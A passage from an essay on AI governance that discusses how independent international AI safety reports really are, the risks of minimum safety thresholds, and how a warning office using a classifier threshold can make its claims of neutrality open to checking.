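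This works only if the offices make different mistakes. If all three bought the same classifier, they would miss the same four attacks, so their agreement would add no evidence. International reports on AI have a milder version of this problem. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a government that finds the same emphasis in both should not count it as two fully independent opinions.

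Governments could also agree on a common minimum threshold and leave each country or company free to be stricter. People with different values might all accept that a model that helps kill thousands needs safeguards, even if they disagree about one that might kill ten. But negotiators tend to agree on whatever the least cautious party will accept, and companies may then treat the minimum as sufficient. Anterola and colleagues' proposal for AI research has this weakness. A minimum is more useful if negotiators state in the agreement that it is not a standard of safety and set a date for revising it.

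### Excuses and shields

Admitting that a warning rests on values could give people an excuse to ignore it, but the office can tell them what ignoring it would imply. Suppose a minister dismisses the warnings because the threshold of 70 depends on a moral judgment she doesn't share. In the trial year, there were 3.3 harmless reports for each real attack among those that scored 70 or more. To ignore them, she would have to believe that missing an attack on a hospital does less harm than about seven days of one technician's work. That would be quite an unusual view, and she can't defend it just by pointing out that values are involved.

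People can also reject a warning because of who issued it. The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026, while 117 countries voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Inquirer reports that the American representative feared influence by authoritarian regimes and complained of "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen. These may be fair reasons to examine the panel's work closely, but they can't show that any of its findings are wrong, because she gave them months before the panel published anything.

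The opposite danger is that designers call a tool neutral to protect it from challenge. If an understanding of AI comes from science rather than ideology, as Guterres put it, then anyone who asks why a report gives more space to catastrophes than to discrimination can look like an opponent of science. Tucker and colleagues asked roughly that question because they want a credible scientific panel.

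Rivera and Holt could avoid this problem by saying which kind of neutrality they claim, because outsiders can check each kind in a different way. If the office says that nobody steered its results, an auditor can ask whether it set the threshold before or after it saw the reports. If it claims to be even-handed, a rural clinic can ask how many attacks on clinics it missed. A hospital manager can test a claim of broad agreement by putting her own cost ratio into the table. If the office says that parliament chose the ratio, a voter can look up the debate.
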